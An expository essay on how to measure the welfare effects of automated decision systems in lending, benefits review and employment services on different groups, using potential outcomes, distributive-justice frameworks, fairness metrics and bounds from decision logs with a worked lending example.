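# Measuring how deployed automated decisions affect the welfare of different groups

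## Automated decisions, welfare, and what is recorded afterwards

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an official makes after seeing the system's score or recommendation. Lenders use such systems to approve loans, benefits agencies to choose which claims to check, employment services to pick jobseekers for training, and courts to help decide whom to release before trial. Most of these systems use a statistical model, fitted to past cases, to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay or a jobseeker is to be out of work a year later, and the organisation acts on the estimate. These systems affect many people. A 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 60% of the US population lived in places whose courts used risk scores.

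Theories of distributive justice concern who should get how much of the good and bad things in life. Applying one to a system already in use requires measuring welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, sets out the usual measures: people's formal rights, their resources (such as income, education and health), the options really open to them, and the outcomes they reach. The organisations that run these systems mostly collect other data. As Liu and colleagues point out, institutions gather data for their own administration, and a study of welfare has to start from those records.

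### What three organisations keep on file

A decision log is the record a system keeps of each case: the person's features (income, past debts, time out of work), the score, the decision, and any outcome the organisation later saw.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits an online US lending platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involved. The researchers had unusually good access to the platform's decision log. For each applicant, they had the application date, every risk variable the platform used, the approval decision, and the loan amounts and interest rates on offer. They also had monthly repayments for 79,251 loans that the platform funded in 2019. The platform withheld its own risk score. The log doesn't contain applicants' stated race or gender, because US law bars lenders from collecting them for loans of this kind. The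 platform estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names, so each applicant's group membership in the audit is only a probability. The data also don't cover how borrowers fared in the rest of their lives.

A lender's log holds even less about the people it refuses. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, another US platform, which issued 53,367 loans that year and rejected 337,277 applications. LendingClub kept different fields for the two groups, and the rejected applicants have no repayments to observe. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-analyses a German bank's log of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The log has no repayment data for the other 5,780 applications.

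Benefits agencies often have to decide whose claims to check. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. This still counts as automated decision-making in the sense used here, because the model influences who is reviewed, and a review can be stressful whatever it finds. People outside the department have very little information about how this affects different groups. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic (sex, race, disability and so on). The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives no such rates.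 It states that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, which is compatible with using a model to choose claims for review.

Employment services that predict who will stay unemployed for a long time use these predictions differently, so even an accurate score does not by itself determine what happens to a jobseeker. Zezulka and Genin (2024) describe two examples in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*. The Flemish service has used its scores to help staff decide whom to contact first, starting with those at highest risk. The Austrian service planned to sort people into those with good prospects, those with bad prospects and everyone else, and to concentrate its support on the last group. A jobseeker with a very high predicted risk would therefore get an early phone call in Flanders but limited help in Austria.

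### Potential outcomes

To talk about what a decision did to someone, one needs a way to write down what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians use potential outcomes for this. Let D stand for the decision, with D = 1 for yes (the loan, the training place) and D = 0 for no. Let Y stand for the person's welfare afterwards. Then Y(1) is the welfare the person would have under decision 1, and Y(0) is the welfare the same person would have under decision 0. Both are facts about one person over one period, but only one of them comes about:

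Y = D · Y(1) + (1 − D) · Y(0)

Realised welfare is Y(1) if D is 1 and Y(0) if D is 0. For example, an applicant wants a loan for a car to get to a better job, and would earn €24,000 next year with the loan and €22,000 without it. If the lender refuses, realised income is €22,000, and no record of the €24,000 can exist because it was never earned.

The equation relies on Kasy's simplifying assumption that one person's welfare does not depend on the decisions made about others. This assumption can fail, for example when a training course helps one jobseeker get a job that another would otherwise have filled.

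Automated decision systems usually predict something other than the welfare of the people they affect. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) distinguishes the target M, which the decision-maker cares about, such as repayment or a worker's productivity, from Y, which the affected person cares about, such as income or days spent in jail. A log built to predict M may record M in detail without including any data on Y.

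It may also lack M for many people, because organisations often see the target only after one of the two decisions. The name for this is selective labels, and it comes in two forms that Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, distinguish in a footnote. Sometimes the target exists for everyone but stays hidden. An unreviewed benefit claim is either correct or incorrect whether or not anyone looks, and a reviewer could go back and find out. Mansouri gives a medical case of the same sort, in which a hospital loses track of patients who get later care outside its network and could recover the facts by linking records. In lending, though, the target usually never comes about for the people refused. With no loan there is nothing to repay, and no amount of searching will turn up whether they repaid it. (The employment service has neither problem, since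 it can usually see who is still unemployed whether or not they had training.)

A refused borrower's welfare can still be measured. The person goes on earning or not earning, paying rent, and perhaps borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, which a survey or a link to tax records could capture. If the lender has no record of this, it is because nobody followed up. But nobody can observe Y(1), the welfare this person would have had if the lender had approved the loan. For an approved borrower, Y(1) can be measured but Y(0), their welfare if refused, cannot.

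More money and effort can recover outcomes that went unrecorded, but not the outcomes people would have had under a different decision. Following up all 2,000 applicants would yield only 2,000 of their 4,000 potential outcomes. Estimating the other 2,000 requires comparing the applicants with other people and having some reason to think the comparison is fair.

### Welfare level, decision effect, deployment effect

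Three quantities are easy to confuse here, though they can differ widely. Suppose an employment service has begun using a score to choose jobseekers for training. It has 1,000 jobseekers from one group and measures welfare by monthly income a year later.

The *welfare level* is how well the group is doing after deployment, whatever the cause. If average income is €1,500 a month, that figure reflects the labour market, schooling, health and many other things besides the score. Gaps between groups can exist before deployment. In the Swiss records from 2003 that Zezulka and Genin use as pre-deployment data, the rate of long-term unemployment was 43.6% among women and 39.7% among men. A similar gap after deployment would not by itself be evidence that the system had caused it.

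The *decision effect* is a person's welfare under the decision they received minus their welfare under the opposite decision. Suppose the service uses the score to send 200 of the 1,000 people to training, and each of them earns €300 a month more than they would have without it. Their decision effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is €300 a month. For someone the service turned down who would have gained as much, it is Y(0) − Y(1), or −€300 a month.

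The *deployment effect* is how much using the system changed the group's welfare, compared with the procedure the organisation would otherwise have used. Suppose that without the score, caseworkers would have picked 180 people, including 120 whom the score also picks. Using the score means that 80 people get training who would otherwise have missed it, while 60 lose training they would have had. If training is worth €300 a month to each of them, the group gains 20 × €300 = €6,000 a month, or €6 per person. In this example, the level is €1,500, the decision effect on those trained is €300, and the deployment effect is €6.

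Let S be the decision under the system and A the decision under the alternative. The deployment effect for one person is then Y(S) − Y(A). Provided the system affects people only through its decisions, this is zero for everyone whom both procedures would treat alike, so the total effect depends entirely on who gets a different decision. If training were worth €200 a month to the 80 people who gain a place and €500 a month to the 60 who lose one, the group would lose €14,000 a month, or €14 per person, even though more of its members got training and everyone who got it benefited. If caseworkers ignore the score, S equals A for almost everyone and the deployment effect is close to zero, however useful the training is. Liu and colleagues report that caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations in a pilot published in 2009.

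Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is typically to apply manual rules and priority categories or leave the matter to an official's discretion. The year before deployment is not a safe substitute for this counterfactual. In 2017, New Jersey moved from judges' discretion towards an algorithmic risk assessment for pretrial release, and detention before trial fell steeply. But the same paper warns that such tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these changes to the tool.

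### A lender with two groups of applicants

The running example is an invented lender that receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, R and B, and uses the same scoring system to decide them all.

| | Group R | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 480 | 240 |
| Approved and defaulted | 120 | 60 |
| Refused | 400 | 700 |

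Among approved borrowers, 80% repay in both group R (480 of 600) and group B (240 of 300). Does the system treat the two groups justly?

One approach is to ask whether the decisions were biased, and the answer depends on the test. This lender exactly meets the test that Kasy and others call predictive parity, because average repayment among approved applicants is equal across the groups. It does badly on another test. Kasy notes that in US law, people often take it as a sign of discrimination when one group's approval rate is below 80% of the other's, and here it is 50%. Predictive parity also calls for caution because it covers only approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for several standard measures of fairness, a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. A lender could even produce equality among the accepted by choosing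 whom to accept.

The audit by Coots and colleagues, a good example of research on bias, tested whether the platform's prices matched its borrowers' risk. It used the lender's profit as the measure, since accurately priced loans should earn about the same return in every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. Coots and colleagues concluded that Black borrowers and men had received relatively favourable terms. This finding is about prices, and a borrower who gets a low price for their risk can still end up worse off for having taken the loan, which repayment data alone would not reveal.

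Another approach is to ask how the decisions affected people's lives. This can give the opposite result to a fairness criterion such as predictive parity, as Kasy and Abebe show with a hypothetical employer. At first the employer knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Both groups are productive enough on average to be worth the wage, so everyone gets a job. The policy fails predictive parity, however, because average productivity differs between the groups. Then the employer acquires a perfect predictor and hires only productive applicants. The policy now passes because every hire in either group is productive, but some people who would have had jobs no longer do, and incomes that were equal have become unequal.

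Kasy concludes that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and that research should instead study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare. This seems right for measurement, but bias is still worth studying. Someone may think it wrong to hold two groups to different standards whatever the consequences, and Kasy grants that bias is worth finding because it is one of the mechanisms that produce unequal welfare.

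Counting refusals also fails to measure welfare, because a refusal can harm some people more than others. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) argues that turning down a qualified applicant may do more harm to people from disadvantaged groups, who often have fewer alternatives. If this is true of group B, its 700 refusals did more harm than the same number would have done in a group with more alternatives, but the lender's log does not record how much harm any refusal did.

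## How theories of distributive justice define the outcome to measure

The lender's log shows who got a loan and who repaid it. To judge from this whether the system is just, someone has to decide how good or bad each result is for the applicant, and what a just spread of results would look like. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, split the problem into four choices:

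1. Utility: how much welfare a person gains or loses through a decision.
2. Groups: whose results to compare.
3. Claims: which features, such as need or merit, are a reason for one person to receive more than another.
4. Pattern: which distribution is just among people with equal claims.

### Scoring a loan decision

Let D be the decision and M the target, with M = 1 for an applicant who repays, or who would repay if given the chance. There are four combinations of decision and target, and each has a weight w:

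u = w11 · D · M + w10 · D · (1 − M) + w01 · (1 − D) · M + w00 · (1 − D) · (1 − M)

The first digit after each w is the decision and the second is the target. For any one applicant, three of the four terms are zero. An approved applicant gets w11 if they repay and w10 if they default. A refused applicant gets w01 if they would have repaid and w00 if they would not. (Baumann and colleagues write Y for the target, but Y already stands for welfare here.)

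Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, would have the people affected, or their representatives, choose the weights with help from experts. In their illustration, a repaid loan is worth +10 to the borrower, and a default is worth −5 because it leaves the borrower in debt. Refusing someone who would have repaid is worth −1, assuming they lose some time but can borrow elsewhere. Refusing someone who would have defaulted is worth 0. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all four weights or adding the same amount to each does not change which group does better.

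Simpler weights will do for the running example: +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for any refusal. The averages are then:

Group R: (480 × 1 + 120 × (−1) + 400 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.36

Group B: (240 × 1 + 60 × (−1) + 700 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.18

The log contains everything this calculation needs because both kinds of refusal count as zero. With the weights +10, −5, −1 and 0, the calculation would also need the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, which the lender never finds out. Without it, group R's average could be anywhere from 3.8 to 4.2, and group B's from 1.4 to 2.1.

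Because refusals count as zero, each group's average is its gain or loss compared with a lender that refuses everybody. For group R, this is a gain of 0.36. That is a deployment effect, though the alternative is an odd one, and it does not measure how rich or poor the members of group R are. Hertweck and colleagues likewise count only the utility that people gain or lose through the decisions, not how well off they are overall. The weights are also assumptions, and they cannot be checked against repayment data.

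Baumann and colleagues would compare groups only if membership in them plausibly causes some of the inequality, directly or indirectly, as race does in a racist society. Without this limit, an organisation could define the groups so that no gap appears. The groups can be narrow, such as women of a particular ethnicity, but gaps between hundreds of tiny groups are hard to interpret morally.

Who has a claim to a benefit narrows the comparison further. If only people who repay have a claim to benefit from lending, the right comparison is between the members of R who would repay and the members of B who would repay. Other theories recognise other claims. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from people's choices but not from their circumstances. The two can be hard to separate. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues,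 2021) gives the example of a parent who stays at home to look after a child, knowing that this may reduce their lifetime earnings. The parent chose the risk, but childcare benefits society, so there is a case for compensating them anyway. An employment service applying such a theory would need to know why each person was out of work as well as for how long.

### What should be distributed

The weights also don't specify what to measure. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) proposed looking at basic capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do, such as move around, eat properly and take part in the life of the community. He found several other measures inadequate, including resources, such as income and wealth, and satisfaction with life. A disabled person may need far more money than others to get about, so equal incomes would leave them able to do less.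 A disabled person with a cheerful temperament may be as satisfied as anyone else, and would have no special claim to help if the aim were equal satisfaction.

Each answer would have an employment service collect different data about the people it sends to training and the people it turns away.

*Resources* are the easiest to record. The service would need data on income, savings, debts and qualifications from before and after the decision, and tax records already hold some of this. Kuppler and colleagues use resources in their analysis and acknowledge that they are setting aside differences in what people can do with them. Under this measure, an extra €300 a month counts the same for a healthy jobseeker as for one with a chronic illness who spends it on getting to work.

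If the aim is *welfare* in the narrow sense of happiness or satisfaction, the service has to ask people how they feel, including those it turned down. Sen's example of a person who is cheerful despite deprivation is a reason to be cautious about the answers. But ignoring feelings altogether also seems wrong. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described someone who can move normally but suffers severe pain from doing so. This person can do what others do and may have just as much money, yet seems to have a good claim to expensive painkillers.

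Measuring *capabilities* requires data on what people could do, including things they decided against. For a jobseeker, this includes whether they could have reached a job in the next town, whether they had childcare, and whether they could afford to turn down a bad offer. Administrative records rarely contain any of this, so the service would need a survey. Baumann and colleagues note that Sen's argument is also a reason to give each group its own set of weights, because the same loan or training place may do more for one group than for another.

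*Opportunities* matter most if justice means giving everyone a fair chance and then letting them live with their choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as whether equality applies at the "starting gate" or to how lives turn out. If two jobseekers receive the same offer of training and one declines it, a later gap in their incomes may not be unjust. To apply this view, the service would have to record offers as well as enrolments. It would also need data on circumstances people did not choose, such as disability and family background, to compare people who made similar choices from different starting points. This is probably the hardest of the four to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as a choice.

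Most evaluations will start with income because income data are already on file. That is a decent practical reason, but it does not show that income is what matters. An evaluation that measures only income would overrate a system that raises incomes by pushing people into jobs they hate.

### Four patterns and two lending rules

Write u(R) and u(B) for the average utility of the two groups, counting only people with equal claims. Baumann and colleagues give a formal criterion for each of four patterns:

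- Equality: u(R) = u(B). The size of any gap measures how far the system is from meeting it.
- Maximin: choose the rule that makes the lower of u(R) and u(B) as high as possible.
- Priority: choose the rule that maximises k × (the lower average) + (the higher average), where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency: u(R) ≥ t and u(B) ≥ t, where t is a threshold for having enough.

The best-known objection to equality is that it can favour levelling down. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between giving two people 1 and 10 and giving them 1 and 1. Someone who cares only about equality has to choose 1 and 1, although nobody is better off for it. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls defended in a version called the difference principle, avoids this by allowing inequalities that benefit the worst-off. But under maximin, even the smallest gain to the worst-off outweighs any loss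 to everyone else. Priority gives the worse-off extra but limited weight, so many small gains to comfortable people can still outweigh a large gain to one person in trouble. Under sufficiency, any particular threshold looks somewhat arbitrary, and inequalities above it do not count.

Now suppose the lender could switch to an alternative rule under which group R averages 0.30 and group B averages 0.20.

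| | Current rule | Alternative rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group R average | 0.36 | 0.30 | |
| Group B average | 0.18 | 0.20 | |
| Gap (equality) | 0.18 | 0.10 | Alternative |
| Lower average (maximin) | 0.18 | 0.20 | Alternative |
| Plain sum | 0.54 | 0.50 | Current |
| Priority, k = 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Current |
| Priority, k = 4 | 1.08 | 1.10 | Alternative |
| Sufficiency, t = 0.15 | Met | Met | No difference |

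The alternative costs R three times as much as it gives B (0.06 against 0.02). Under priority it is therefore better only if the worse-off group counts more than three times as much:

0.20k + 0.30 > 0.18k + 0.36, so 0.02k > 0.06, so k > 3

Two prioritarians could disagree about these rules. The result under sufficiency also depends on the threshold. Both rules pass at t = 0.15, only the alternative passes at t = 0.19, and neither passes at t = 0.25. Baumann and colleagues suggest combining patterns by pursuing equality only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. If the lender would use the current rule without a fairness requirement, that condition excludes the alternative, because the alternative makes group R worse off.

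Hertweck and colleagues made this kind of comparison using German credit records. They counted only people who repay, applied maximin to women and men, and tried many pairs of approval thresholds. The rule that earned the bank the most left women with lower average utility than men. Some other rules gave the worse-off group much higher utility and still made a profit. But most of the rules on the frontier, where neither the bank nor the worse-off group could gain without the other losing, would have lost the bank money.

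All these verdicts depend on whether the formulas use welfare gains or welfare levels. Suppose that, without any loans from this lender, welfare would average 1.0 in group R and 2.0 in group B, in the same units. Adding the gains from lending gives welfare levels of 1.36 and 2.18 under the current rule, and 1.30 and 2.20 under the alternative. Group R is now the worse-off group, and the current rule is better on both equality and maximin, even though the lender and its decisions are the same. Readers therefore cannot interpret a maximin result without knowing whether it is based on welfare levels or gains.

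### Group averages and individual lives

Most theories of distributive justice are about individuals, and a group's average can badly misrepresent its members. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi show this for sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). To put numbers on their case, suppose a person needs €1,000 a month. If 95% of a group have €1,020 and 5% have nothing, the average is €969, so the group falls short even though almost everyone in it has enough. A group in which 95% have €950 and 5% have €3,000 would pass with an average of €1,052.50, although almost everyone in it has too little.

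The lending example has the same problem. Under the current rule, the average was 0.36 in group R and 0.18 in group B, both above the threshold of 0.15. But each applicant received 1, 0 or −1, so only those who repaid a loan reached the threshold. They made up 48% of group R and 24% of group B.

Applying maximin to individuals leads to the stranger conclusion that the best rule is to refuse everyone, because every defaulter ends up at −1. Hertweck and colleagues propose looking at the worst-off 5% of people instead of the single worst-off person, which guards against outliers, but it wouldn't help here because 9% of all applicants default. The problem arises partly from counting only the effects of the decisions. In terms of overall welfare, the worst-off people might well be among those refused.

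Hertweck and colleagues argue that comparisons between groups serve a different purpose from the theory of justice itself. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people will get less than they should, and it is a further injustice if these people come disproportionately from one group. An evaluator should therefore measure both the outcome for the whole population and how it differs between groups. Under sufficiency, this means measuring the share of all people who have enough, and whether that share is similar in each group. Under maximin, it means measuring how the worst-off 5% of the population are doing, and whether the worst-off 5% of each group are doing about equally well.

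Group fairness criteria look egalitarian because they usually require some number to be equal across groups, but that number can come from a theory that attaches no value to equality between individuals. A system can therefore pass such a test and still be unjust. If a bank clerk decides every loan application by tossing a coin, no group is at a disadvantage, but applicants who deserve the same treatment get very different results. A group test could instead require the shortfall to be small in every group, even if it is smaller in some than in others.

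Hertweck and colleagues draw another distinction that affects what data an evaluator needs. An evaluator can check equality or sufficiency by measuring how people are actually doing, but checking maximin or priority requires a comparison with what other feasible rules would have produced. A survey of welfare levels could show that every group has enough, but not that the worst-off group is doing as well as possible, because that requires estimating the deployment effect of each alternative.

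### What the standard fairness metrics assume

Baumann and colleagues show that the usual fairness metrics are special cases of their framework, with the equality pattern and particular answers to the other questions. Take statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. Let approval be worth w1 and refusal w0, whether or not the person would repay. A group's average utility is then

w0 + (w1 − w0) × (the group's approval rate)

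and two groups have equal averages exactly when they have equal approval rates. In the running example the approval rates are 60% and 30%, so with w1 = 1 and w0 = 0 the gap in utility is 0.30.

As a technical term in this field, equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. The same formula produces this requirement when applied only to those people, and it produces predictive parity when applied only to people the lender approved.

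| Metric | Weights | Who has a claim | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | w11 = w10, w01 = w00, and the two pairs differ | Every applicant | A loan is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay |
| Equality of opportunity | w11 and w01 differ | Those who would repay | The consequences for people who would default do not matter |
| Predictive parity | w11 and w10 differ | Those approved | The consequences for people refused do not matter |

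The lender in the example meets predictive parity, which here means that average utility among approved borrowers is 0.6 in both groups (360 divided by 600, and 180 divided by 300). The difference between 0.36 and 0.18 comes entirely from the applicants the lender refused.

Baumann and colleagues think people can reasonably dispute these assumptions. A loan may help someone even if they later default, for instance by getting them through a bad winter. And it is not obvious why a lender should ignore what happens to defaulters, who may be the people it harms most.

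All three metrics also assume that the weights are the same in every group. If members of group B have nowhere else to borrow, and each refusal lowers their welfare by 0.2, their average falls from 0.18 to 0.04. Sometimes institutions make the consequences unequal on purpose, as with fines that rise with income. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows mathematically that if people respond to incentives, an institution can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity across groups. To do so, it may have to attach different consequences to the same decision for different groups, and someone who looked only at the decisions would miss this unequal treatment.

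A medical example from Baumann and colleagues shows how much harm a wrong assumption about utility can do. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. Patients lose the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life if they go untreated, 0.8 years if they are treated and have side effects, and nothing if they are treated and have none. Patients with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lose an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 years if treated, so they are better off without the drug. The break-even point is a 50% chance, and the hospital treats everyone above it. It treats a smaller share of patients from a minority group because fewer of them are above that point. To treat equal shares of both groups, as statistical parity requires, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug is likely to harm, or withhold it from majority patients whom it is likely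 to help. Doing some of each would make both groups worse off.

The four-part framework has no obvious place for Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, under which a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, whatever pattern results. A follower of Nozick would examine the history of each transaction and consider group averages irrelevant.

### Whether to measure fairness or welfare

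Kasy's view that most fairness definitions reflect the decision-maker's interests rests on an argument about profit. Suppose an employer pays a wage between 0 and 1 to workers whose productivity is either 0 or 1. If the employer could make more money by hiring more people from one group and fewer from another, then something besides profit, such as prejudice, may be affecting its decisions. Economists have long defined one kind of discrimination this way, and under strong extra assumptions the definition leads to predictive parity. The test detects lost profit, although an employer who fails it is also treating a group badly.

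Kasy backs this up with a theorem. Compared with an employer who knows everyone's productivity, a real one loses

w × P(hired, M = 0) + (1 − w) × P(not hired, M = 1)

because each unproductive hire costs a wage and each productive person missed would have brought in 1 − w. Kasy proves that as this loss shrinks towards zero, so do the gaps between groups on equality of opportunity, on false positive rates and on predictive parity. At zero, the employer is in the same position as Kasy and Abebe's employer with the perfect predictor, and passes all of these tests. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are productive, it also hires 60% of one and 30% of the other. Statistical parity is an exception to Kasy's claim, since it makes no allowance for differences in productivity, and this employer fails it.

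The theorem shows that a company can pass several well-known fairness tests by being very good at making money, however unequal the results are for the people it assesses. It does not quite show that these criteria are only about profit, because real predictions are imperfect and an employer may have to give up money to satisfy equality of opportunity.

Equal treatment rates do not guarantee equal welfare either. Kasy gives an example in which a person's welfare is Y(D) = D − A, where D is 1 for people who are treated, A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group, and both are otherwise 0. Treatment adds one unit to anyone's welfare, and the disadvantaged group starts one unit behind. If half of each group is treated, average welfare is 0.5 in the advantaged group and −0.5 in the disadvantaged group. Equalizing the averages would require treating everyone in the disadvantaged group and no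 one in the advantaged group, which is the largest possible violation of statistical parity.

In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) ask how much each person's welfare would have to count for a lender's decisions to be the best ones for society. Suppose that two applicants have the same credit score, but a loan would raise the poorer one's welfare twice as much. A lender that goes by the score is indifferent between them. A planner maximising total welfare would be indifferent only if they counted the richer applicant's welfare twice as much as the poorer one's, a weighting that few people would defend if someone stated it openly.

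One good reply to Kasy is that discrimination can be wrong whatever its consequences. Suppose that a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, and she gets the same loan from a competitor an hour later. Her welfare is almost unchanged, but the bank has still wronged her. Someone who takes this seriously needs evidence about how the bank made its decisions, and welfare data can't replace that evidence.

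Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts, like Kasy, that we can learn much about what happens to people from the statistical properties of algorithms, but also objects to the emphasis on comparing groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, had flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks whether the tool would have been just without that disparity. Locking people up for crimes they have not yet committed may wrong all of them, and so may giving them no real way to challenge a score. Comparing error rates or welfare between groups would not reveal a wrong done equally to everyone.

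Another reply is that merit may be a legitimate claim. It helps here to separate prediction from allocation, as Kuppler and colleagues do in their 2021 paper and at greater length in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022). They call a prediction fair if its errors do not fall systematically on some people more than others, and an allocation just if it follows a well-justified principle, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. In one of their examples, a university department predicts how often other researchers will cite each person's work. It can use the prediction to interview the most promising job candidates, which rewards desert, or to offer career support to the employees with the weakest prospects, which responds to need. The Flemish and Austrian employment services differed in much the same way over how to treat people with a high predicted risk of unemployment.

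On this account, a bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be acting justly, because repayment is a reasonable sign of desert. Its predictions are still unfair if they underestimate how likely women are to repay, as they do here. Rewarding desert treats people as responsible for what they do, which is one way of respecting them as equals. But Kuppler and colleagues accept that desert is a poor guide when it depends on luck, such as the family someone was born into, and for many borrowers it is very hard to tell how much of their ability to repay is luck and how much is their own doing. One can often assess lending without settling this question. In the running example, repayment matters because default hurts the borrower, which would be a reason to consider it even if nobody deserved anything.

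The reply most relevant to measurement concerns responsibility. In Kasy's example the disadvantaged group starts one unit behind, and nothing in the example suggests that the decision-maker caused this. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* distinguishes local justice, which concerns how a particular organisation allocates a particular good, from the justice of society's basic structure. A small lender, for example, did not create the income gap between two groups and could not close it without going bankrupt. Kasy's suggestion of a weighted average, with some weight on the decision-maker's profits, partly addresses this reply but leaves open who should pay for closing the gap.

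It seems reasonable to hold a lender responsible for its deployment effect on each group, and governments responsible for the welfare levels that result from all causes combined. This division is less clear for public agencies. Like a lender, an employment service did not cause most of its clients' disadvantages, but reducing them is a large part of what the state pays it to do.

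## What decision logs can show on their own

A decision log is the easiest evidence to get about a system in use, because the organisation already has it. How much it can show about justice between groups depends on the metric. The hypothetical lender could calculate some metrics exactly from its log, but for others the log is consistent with such a wide range of values that nobody could tell which group does better.

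Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. When a quantity is not identified, the data may still give *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with them. Unlike a margin of error, bounds do not necessarily shrink as more people apply. A lender with a million applicants could have bounds just as wide as a lender with a thousand, because neither lender sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

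### Exact figures and bounds for the lender

Because of selective labels, we don't know how many refused applicants in each group would have repaid. Let x(R) be this number for group R and x(B) for group B. The lender refused 400 people in R and 700 in B, so x(R) could be anything from 0 to 400 and x(B) anything from 0 to 700. Without further assumptions, all of these values are equally consistent with the log.

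A metric is identified if it does not depend on x. Approval rates don't, and neither do repayment rates among approved borrowers, so the log settles whether the lender meets statistical parity and predictive parity. With the weights from the previous section, a group's average utility is

u = (w11 × repaid + w10 × defaulted + w01 × x + w00 × (refused − x)) / applicants

If refusal is worth the same to everyone, as it was for the averages of 0.36 and 0.18, w01 equals w00 and x cancels out. Suppose instead that a wrongful refusal, meaning the refusal of someone who would have repaid, costs the applicant 1, so that w01 = −1, while the other weights stay as they were. Then:

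u(R) = 0.36 − x(R)/1,000, which lies between −0.04 and 0.36

u(B) = 0.18 − x(B)/1,000, which lies between −0.52 and 0.18

In general, the width of the interval is the refusal rate multiplied by the difference between w01 and w00. It is wider for B because the lender refused 70% of B and 40% of R. A log is therefore least informative about the group with the highest refusal rate, which is often the group evaluators worry about most.

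Equality of opportunity compares the share of would-be repayers the lender approved in each group. In group R this share is 480/(480 + x(R)), which is 100% if none of the refused applicants would have repaid and 54.5% if all of them would have. In group B it is 240/(240 + x(B)), which lies between 25.5% and 100%. The gap could be anything from 45.5 percentage points in B's favour to 74.5 in R's favour.

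| Quantity | Group R | Group B | Gap (R minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Repayment rate among approved | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Average utility, all refusals worth 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average utility, wrongful refusal costs 1 | −0.04 to 0.36 | −0.52 to 0.18 | −0.22 to 0.88 |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 54.5% to 100% | 25.5% to 100% | −45.5 to +74.5 points |
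| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 23.1% to 100% | 7.9% to 100% | −76.9 to +92.1 points |
| Share of all applicants who would repay | 48% to 88% | 24% to 94% | −46 to +64 points |

Metrics for individuals have the same problem. If a wrongful refusal counts as a welfare loss of 1, the people who end up at −1 are the defaulters and the wrongly refused. They make up between 12% and 52% of group R and between 6% and 76% of group B. The log can't show how many people the system leaves badly off, or which group has more of them.

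Real logs can be less informative than this invented one. The German bank's log described earlier shows only that between 1.7% and 60.8% of all its applications would have ended in default. LendingClub rejected 86% of its applications in 2012, so the interval for the share of all applications that would have ended in repayment is 86 percentage points wide.

### How far an assumption narrows the bounds

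We can plausibly assume that the lender has some skill, so that in each group the people it refused would have repaid at a rate no higher than the 80% among those it approved. Then x(R) would be at most 320 and x(B) at most 560, so the lender would have approved at least 60% of the would-be repayers in R and at least 30% of those in B. This assumption narrows the range of possible gaps very little, still leaving anything from −40 to +70 points.

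Assuming a specific repayment rate among refused applicants gives a definite answer. If 40% of those refused in each group would have repaid, the lender approved 75% of the applicants in R who would repay (480 of 640) and 46% of those in B (240 of 520). If each wrongful refusal counts as −1, average utility would be 0.20 in R and −0.10 in B. However, the log contains no evidence that 40% is more accurate than 10% or 70%.

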